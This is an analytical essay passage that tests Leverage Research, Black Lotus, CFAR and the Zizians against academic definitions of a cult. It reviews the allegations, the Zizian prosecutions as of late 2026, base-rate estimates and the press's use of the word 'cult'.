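Researchers soon found that Connection Theory didn't explain everything, and some turned to "bodywork", a mixture of movement, touch and what others would call energy healing. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other signals that nobody consciously notices. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but over time many researchers became convinced that the occult was real. Even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around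 somebody's beliefs about demons. Teams kept their research secret from one another, so the saner teams couldn't check the others. Some people grew paranoid about sabotage, and factions eventually fought each other with occult rituals.

Leverage's own history covers the same period in drier language. In 2018 its teams began "intention research", which set them against each other and seemed to be harming some of them. Anders dissolved the project in June 2019 with a month's notice. A small organisation of the same name went on to study the history of science, but its November 2024 summary of the old research still describes minds as connected by "high-bandwidth non-verbal communication".

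In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a researcher at Leverage Research from 2017 to 2019, published an account reporting substantial psychological harm from the research. Leverage accepts that she had bad experiences but disputes much of the substance of her account. In the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, someone who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 partly corroborated it. This visitor wrote that people there worked about 80 hours a week and planned to turn themselves into figures like Elon Musk. The visitor heard no talk of demons, but was there three years before Curzi.

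Curzi's account prompted an inquiry, summarized in LessWrong's *Leverage Research*. The investigator contacted 45 former and current team members and interviewed 15. Almost all of them described their time as positive overall, though most also recalled very difficult periods. Most disagreed with Curzi's general picture but believed she was honestly describing her own experience. The report, published in April 2022, estimated that three to five of about 43 people (roughly 7% to 12%) had had very negative experiences.

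The investigator sat on the board of Paradigm, Leverage's sister company, and two-thirds of the people he contacted did not give interviews. Anyone who felt badly hurt had good reason to stay away, so the estimate may well be too low. Even so, there are too many positive accounts to ignore. Cathleen, the project's former head of operations, wrote its longest defence, though Leverage counts her among the people with very negative experiences. She wrote that colleagues had relied on the project for friends, income, romance and a chance to improve the world, and that its collapse hit them hard.

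### Testing Leverage against the criteria

Lifton's cult of confession nearly describes the psychology teams. In September 2021 a friend of several members wrote anonymously in *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* that Leverage expected paid staff to have sessions with a trainer who also judged their work. Leverage Research replied that charting and debugging had always been optional. A former employee with happy memories agreed, adding that trainers had no say over pay and that staff could change trainers or refuse one, but also thought that two smaller groups had expected their members to train each other.

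Both sides may be right, because junior researchers may not have felt free even if the policy gave them a choice. The sessions were about beliefs, and nobody has shown that Leverage made people confess to sins. Still, a researcher who had begun to doubt the organisation and reported every belief honestly would have disclosed those doubts to it.

Milieu control fits a member who got home, work, therapy and romance from Leverage much better than one with a life outside it. Brennan writes that the researchers all lived together, but according to the anonymous post, perhaps half lived in Leverage's Oakland apartment building. Leverage provided meals and transport, handled people's mail, and dealt with mental health crises set off by sessions. Until 2016 staff needed permission to publish anything long online, and the post describes a stern reprimand for someone who had started an unrelated personal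 blog. Leverage answered that, as far as Anders could recall, it had never refused permission for ordinary personal writing. The happy former employee lived elsewhere after a short stay, had two partners and a counsellor from outside Leverage, and discussed its research with all three.

Doctrine over person fits better than sacred science, since some members trusted a chart or a belief report over their own experience. The claim the 2014 visitor heard, that Connection Theory had "solved psychology", sounds like a sacred science, but researchers revised the theory, later looked beyond it, and argued openly about whether bodywork did anything.

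The remaining criteria fit loosely. Leverage had plenty of jargon, and self-improvement of that kind never ends, but the accounts barely mention the guilt over impurity that Lifton described. Mystical manipulation would require leaders to have staged the demons, but nobody has shown that they did, and members seem to have frightened one another. The post also reports a belief that no other organisation had a real chance of saving the world, which is a mild version of dispensing of existence. The former employee never shared that belief and kept donating to other groups.

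Lifton's narrower 1991 test also requires a leader whom members worship, and the evidence on this is mixed. According to the post, many members ranked Anders among the best theorists in the world, and his power was a constant theme. The former employee dealt mainly with a team leader and hardly thought about Anders until the final year, when colleagues criticised him for failing to settle their conflicts. Leverage's own history describes Anders as having little skill or experience in management. If he had once held charismatic authority in Weber's sense, many members had evidently stopped recognising it by that final year.

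Exploitation is another criterion in the test. Leverage confirmed that Anders had three long-term, consensual relationships with women who worked for it or its affiliates, and that it had no policy on dating. The post called these questionable management decisions, and its author almost regretted mentioning them. They created an obvious conflict of interest, but they don't show that an inner circle was living off the members.

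Brennan's interviewees said no single person was to blame, and they remembered everyone in the worst teams as both a victim and a perpetrator. Leverage therefore does not meet the 1991 test for a cult, even though its psychology teams were high-demand groups by any ordinary standard. This kind of harm is also harder to prevent, because when colleagues hurt each other in good faith, there is no predatory leader for the community to ban.

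The differences between Leverage's teams are the best evidence for Brennan's theory. The team that built Reserve, a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, while people inside Leverage regarded those who spent ten hours at a time on debugging as "cultier". The teams shared a founder and were exposed to the same ideas, so neither can explain the difference. Their activities might, although people weren't assigned to teams at random. Leverage was reluctant to fire anyone and moved poor fits between groups, and troubled researchers may have drifted towards the teams that offered to fix them.

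### Black Lotus, Nonlinear, Benton House and CFAR

Black Lotus had a dominant leader, the CFAR volunteer whom two people accused of abuse in 2018. The camp took its view of reality from a roleplaying game, *Mage: the Ascension*, and he had a great deal of control because he supposedly understood this framework best. He persuaded some members that he was a genius who would do extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that any amount of their time or money was worth spending to cure him. When a follower objected to something he had done, he asked several others for their opinions and sent one who agreed with him to persuade the objector.

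He also taught that people are selfish and deceive themselves about it. One interviewee considered that teaching the worst harm, worse than the violations of sexual boundaries or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust anyone again. These are former members' allegations, and Brennan describes no trial that tested them. Another member told Brennan that the leader had rescued him from a dead-end job by putting him in charge of building the camp, where he ran a team of a dozen and found he was good at it.

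Brennan thinks Black Lotus would have been fine without its leader. If so, the group fits the theory poorly. Building a camp in the desert is the kind of practical project that Brennan expects to keep a group sane, but it did not protect people from a man who wanted to control them.

The evidence on Nonlinear, an AI safety organisation, is more contested. In 2023 it was accused of isolating staff who lived with their employers, and it published a rebuttal. Disputed accusations can't confirm Brennan's pattern, but the staff did depend on their employer for housing, which Brennan warns against.

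Benton House shows that high demands alone don't cause the harm. Its members devoted themselves to a cause at a pace that Blume now thinks nobody could have kept up forever. But working for the cause meant going out and learning skills that employers would pay for. Blume now works as a programmer and gives to charities for AI safety and global health.

Brennan also puts CFAR on the healthier side, although all its work was on psychology. It tried new techniques mostly on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped those that didn't seem to leave people happier and better off. This was a weak test of whether a technique worked, since Leverage's trainees also seemed to be improving, but it was probably more useful as a safeguard, because the volunteers went home afterwards. The staff did not have that distance, as Taylor's account of managers debugging their employees shows. When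 CFAR later invited current and former staff to talk about what had gone unsaid there, a former head of workshops declined, writing in the comments on the Leverage post that he could not believe he would be welcome or safe.

### What the wider community contributes

Colin Campbell's concept of the cultic milieu can help connect high-demand groups to the community around them. Rationalists tend to distrust conventional experts, and they meet at the same houses and events, where a new group can easily find recruits. Leverage hired heavily from this community. It helped run the Pareto Fellowship, a summer programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and then hired 4 of the 18 fellows. One former fellow wrote that parts of the programme felt like a psychological experiment conducted without informed consent.

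Unlike the people in Campbell's milieu, rationalists and effective altruists did not tolerate Leverage. Its staff went to fewer parties because they had to defend their employer there, and the happy former employee received hate mail. Brennan believes this hostility deepened their isolation, and advises people to stay friends with anyone in a troubled group without making them justify being in it. That is sensible advice for friends, but newcomers need to be told about the group's problems. People close to Leverage had long known about the secrecy and the trainers, yet in 2021 the anonymous poster kept meeting people who had never heard about either.

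Bay Area culture may also be part of the cause. Brennan points out that groups there with no tie to the rationalists, from the Esalen retreat centre to Circling groups, have long been preoccupied with how minds and groups work. Leverage's bodywork came from that culture, not from the Sequences. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anybody else, but that their dysfunction is more interesting.

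## The case that the label explains little: the Zizians, belief and base rates

If the word "cult" explains anything about these communities, it should explain the Zizians, the offshoot that journalists most often call a cult. They are associates and readers of Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz. The Associated Press describes them as bright young computer scientists who seem to hold radical views on AI, gender identity, veganism and animal rights.

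The Zizians came out of the rationalist community and turned against it. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and several others at a protest against CFAR in California. By the time the court cases began, rationalists were posting warnings that LaSota was dangerous and resembled a cult leader. In these warnings they called the people around her "Zizians", according to *The post-rationalist murder spree’s so-called “cult” leader has finally been arrested*, a press article reposted by the Cult Education Institute. LaSota and her friends reject the name.

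### Six deaths or eight

The Associated Press links six deaths to the group, including those of two members. In 2022 members allegedly attacked Curtis Lind, a landlord in California, and one of them, Emma Borhanian, died during the attack. That December someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of member Michelle Zajko, in their Pennsylvania home. In January 2025 someone killed Lind, the main witness against his accused attackers. Days later a traffic stop in Vermont turned into a shootout in which David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, died and another agent killed Felix Bauckholt, a member of the group.

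Andy Ngo, an American journalist who writes about the far left, counts eight deaths. The publisher's announcement for his book, *The Zizians: Inside a Trans Death Cult* (Ngo, 2026), mentions "eight violent deaths" without listing them. In Human Events' interview *ANDY NGO to POSOBIEC* (2026), Ngo called all eight "very violent, brutal". The two beyond the six may be former members who died in 2018 and 2021, both reportedly by suicide. If Ngo is counting them, his total mixes suicides with shootings, and readers who see only the number will assume all eight were killings.

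### The prosecutions

By early December 2026 there was no reported verdict in any of the cases.

In Pennsylvania, District Attorney Tanner Rouse charged Michelle Zajko in June with murdering her parents. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *A former Delco woman tied to the Zizians extremist group* (2026), investigators say the gun used in the killings also fired casings found behind her Vermont home, where she had practised shooting. They also found a list of mistakes on her phone, which included leaving casings at the scene. Rouse conceded that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. He said he believed that Zajko had planned and carried out the killings, probably with help, but the San Mateo Daily Journal quotes him acknowledging that someone else may have fired the gun.

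Zajko denies killing her parents, as she did in a 20-page handwritten statement from jail, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ex-Delco woman linked to extremist group denies killing her parents* (2025) reported more than a year before the charges. In a later court filing, she suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. Investigators believe that LaSota and a third associate, Daniel Blank, travelled to Pennsylvania with her that day, but Rouse charged only Zajko.

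In Vermont, federal prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut of opening fire on Maland. She has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. In July her lawyer wrote that there were reasons to question the "accuracy and forthrightness" of the officers' accounts (Keays, *‘Substantial concerns’*, 2026). He had waited 18 months for the government's evidence and feared that officers might delete material from their private phones (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). A hearing on 28 September was the first in more than a year. The judge said she would now supervise the sharing of evidence and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

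In Maryland, LaSota, Zajko and Blank face state trespassing, gun and drug charges after police found them living in box trucks on private land in February 2025. The trial was postponed from early 2026 to June and then to October. LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. In March her lawyers said she might not be mentally competent to stand trial. She objected, but the judge ordered an evaluation. In November Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would represent herself.

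The California cases have moved slowly too. Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham are awaiting a murder trial over the 2022 attack on Lind, in which Borhanian died. Prosecutors have charged Maximilian Snyder with killing Lind in 2025. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported early in 2026 that the court had postponed Dao and Leatham's trial several times. Dao's lawyer said his client was not guilty and that competency hearings had halted the proceedings.

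### Belief or control

Academics who study abusive groups often treat the doctrine as an excuse and attribute the real control to threats, lost sleep, isolation and a manipulative leader. But most of the people Ozy Brennan interviewed for Asterisk insisted that the beliefs were the core of the problem in their own groups.

Brennan applies this to the Zizians, saying they turned to violence because they believed an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how a rational agent should choose) under which they should always escalate when threatened. They had argued for this theory seriously and coherently long before anyone was hurt.

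A rule like that can deter threats, but only from people who know about it and believe it. Nobody gains by threatening a person who is certain to fight back whatever the consequences, so a person with that reputation may never have to fight. But a border agent who stops a car has probably never heard of the rule, so the driver would face all the danger of fighting without any of the protection.

Many people enjoy a strange theory without acting on it, but rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", or following a belief through to all its consequences, and "agency", or pursuing goals even when that requires breaking rules. Brennan credits these habits with the community's early warnings about AI and its sound views on COVID-19, but thinks they are dangerous together. A new theory of how to live has no track record, whereas enough people have lived conventionally for us to know roughly how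 that turns out.

There is no quick, low-risk way to find out that always escalating is a mistake, though some other theories can be tested that way. In *Zizians*, a review of Ngo's book for the magazine Quillette, Kay (2026) recalls Johann Heinrich Schönherr, a Prussian preacher who traced the universe to two beings, one of fire and one of water. Immanuel Kant advised him to try living on light and water alone, and hunger made him stop within days.

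Snyder's case is the best support for the belief explanation. Brennan writes that before the arrest, Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If that is right, and if Snyder did kill Lind, LaSota cannot have used sleep deprivation or isolation to bring about the killing. Hassan's checklist does little to explain how a blog influences someone who reads it alone.

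But Brennan also admits that anything written about the Zizians' inner life is speculative, because there are no former members to interview and the Zizians tend to cut off their old friends. That is hard to square with Brennan's next claim, that the evidence for the role of decision theory is "unequivocal". People who knew the Zizians beforehand can report which ideas they argued for, but not what happened in the house afterwards, where any coercion would have taken place. And someone who had little contact with LaSota could still have been pressured by others in the circle.

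The Zizians showed signs of isolation. Several people told Brennan that the main evidence that someone had become a Zizian was that they vanished from the internet for a few months and then turned up in the news, wanted for murder. In 2021, partly in reaction to the pandemic, Zajko gave up bioinformatics research at a Philadelphia hospital and moved to rural Vermont, where the Inquirer says she lived with other Zizians.

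The group also believed that half of the brain can sleep while the other half stays awake, and practised techniques meant to cause this. Brennan thinks the techniques probably made members less able to reason. Hassan lists loss of sleep as a method of control, though it isn't known whether anyone made members do this or they chose to.

According to the repost on the Cult Education Institute's site, the two people who died in 2018 and 2021 were former members, and the second had collected testimonials against LaSota. This complicates the claim that nobody ever left. The person who died in 2018 had been practising the sleep technique intensively. After the death, LaSota wrote a long blog post alleging that this person was "nongood" and had been doing it wrong. This comes very close to what Lifton called doctrine over person, because LaSota treated a death that might have raised doubts about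 the technique as the person's own failing.

The decision theory doesn't fit all of the violence either. It fits a quarrel with a landlord or a traffic stop better, because either can feel like a threat, and prosecutors have also accused the group of using violence when people challenge its worldview. But the motive for killing the Zajkos remains unclear. Anonymous sources told the Inquirer that Zajko, their only child, may have expected to inherit several million dollars. People with no such philosophy have also killed witnesses.

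Even where the theory fits, belief alone can't explain why a few of LaSota's readers acted and the others did not. She set out her ideas on a public blog, and prosecutors have charged only a handful of people with violence. Isolation may be part of the answer, and Brennan agrees that it probably made the beliefs seem more plausible. The trials could help settle how much belief and isolation each contributed, because prosecutors have a large download of messages from Zajko's phone, and the evidence in Youngblut's case will include material on other people under investigation.

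### Is the rate unusual?

Abuse and even murder happen everywhere, and a philosophical justification makes a case more interesting to talk about but doesn't make such cases more common. So Brennan's interviewee may be right that rationalists are only "more interestingly dysfunctional" than other people.

To test this, we need a base rate, meaning how often the same thing happens in a comparable population. Brennan's half-dozen strange groups formed over about fifteen years. To get a rate per member per year, we divide the number of groups by the number of members multiplied by the number of years.

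The community has no membership roll, and its size depends on whether we count the people who live in Berkeley group houses or everyone who reads LessWrong. A survey of the forum would count only those who chose to answer, so the table uses three assumed sizes. Its rate for killings counts the four victims from outside the group (the Zajkos, Lind and Maland) and assumes that the murder charges over their deaths are all true. It leaves out the two members who died. Including one of them, Borhanian, whose death is part of the California murder case, would raise each rate by a quarter.

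| Assumed number of members | Strange groups per 100,000 members per year | Killings of outsiders per 100,000 members per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 1.3 |

The US homicide rate, around six a year per 100,000 people in recent years, is at least a rough benchmark for the rate of killings. A rationalist community of 5,000 people would have a rate close to that, and one of 20,000 would have a rate well below it.

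Still, the national figure is a lenient standard, because programmers and graduate students commit far fewer murders than the population as a whole. The right comparison would be with people of similar age, education and income. The four killings are also not independent, because they all involve one small circle.

There is no benchmark for the strange groups, because nobody records how many form each year per 100,000 doctoral students, start-up employees or people who go on meditation retreats. A researcher who tried to count them would have to apply Brennan's loose definition consistently and search just as hard as Brennan, an insider who knows of groups that the article leaves unnamed for privacy reasons. An outsider counting strange house-shares among meditators would miss most of them, and the rationalists would look worse simply because someone had looked more closely at them.

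The count is also too small to show whether rationalists have an unusual number of cults. If such groups arise at random, a community that averages anywhere from about two to thirteen of them every fifteen years could plausibly have produced six in this period. Some of Brennan's half-dozen did no apparent harm, and leaving those out makes the count smaller and the estimate less certain.

Even if the wider community is no more dangerous than a large university, something about the Zizians still needs explaining. Early in 2026 seven of them were in jail awaiting trial and two were dead. If the charges are true, a circle of not many more than nine people killed four outsiders in a little over two years, which would be abnormal next to any comparison group.

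### What the word does

The last objection is that calling the group a "cult" prejudges the evidence. The word implies a leader, obedient followers and a common purpose, all of which the defendants deny. LaSota's lawyers told the court that she rejects the term Zizian and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult. Zajko says LaSota is a close friend whom she loves, not her leader. "My friends and I aren't a murder cult," she wrote in her statement from jail, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). She complained that the press had portrayed them as both Satan's lapdogs and the Manson family.

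People facing long sentences have good reason to say this, and a devoted follower might say it too. But if there was no leader, the cases may have less in common than the label suggests. Blank's lawyer argued that a court should not hold Blank just because of who he was with when police arrested him. Scolforo and Whittle (2026) reported in *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* that Blank got bail in February, on condition that he live alone and wear a GPS tracker.

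Their article also shows how inconsistently the press uses the word "cult". The Associated Press text refers to "a group known to outsiders as Zizians", but Fortune's headline has "cult member". Elsewhere the agency writes "cultlike", as does VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026), which also uses "loosely connected small group". The Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* (2026) opens by describing a "transgender death-obsessed cult". Like Ngo's subtitle, that phrase invites readers to connect the violence with being transgender, which has nothing to do with the charges.

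Press coverage has affected one of the cases. The Maryland landowner, James Broadwater, had given LaSota and Zajko until the next morning to leave, but after talking to his wife he called the police. State trooper Brandon Jeffries told him to google "Zizians". A dispatcher had mentioned an Associated Press article about the six deaths, published the day before. Jeffries later testified that the coverage had made him more suspicious, as had the group's tactical gear, which included ammunition on gun belts. He wrote of the "Zizians Cult" in his report. Federal prosecutors now defend the search of the trucks partly by arguing that media reports gave officers reason to think the group might be violent.

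Blaming all this on one word would be unfair, because an article about six deaths would put any officer on guard, whatever it called the people involved. But when a court may have to weigh newspaper reports, it matters whether those reports described members as suspects in particular killings or as part of a death cult.

The substitutes have problems too. "New religious movement", which most sociologists of religion prefer, is an odd name for a circle of vegan computer scientists who argue about decision theory. "High-demand group" is less loaded, but it implies that somebody made demands, which is in doubt in Snyder's case. Calling a group "cultlike" avoids a firm claim but leaves unclear which features of a cult it has.

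Careful language can also hide abuse. If a group isolates its members and blames them when its methods hurt them, their families may need to hear a word that frightens them, and "loosely connected small group" won't. The rationalists who compared LaSota to a cult leader years before the shootout in Vermont were trying to protect people. But a specific warning can be just as urgent without the word "cult". A parent who hears that people in the group cut off their friends and experiment with their sleep knows what to look for, without first having to argue about whether the group is a cult.
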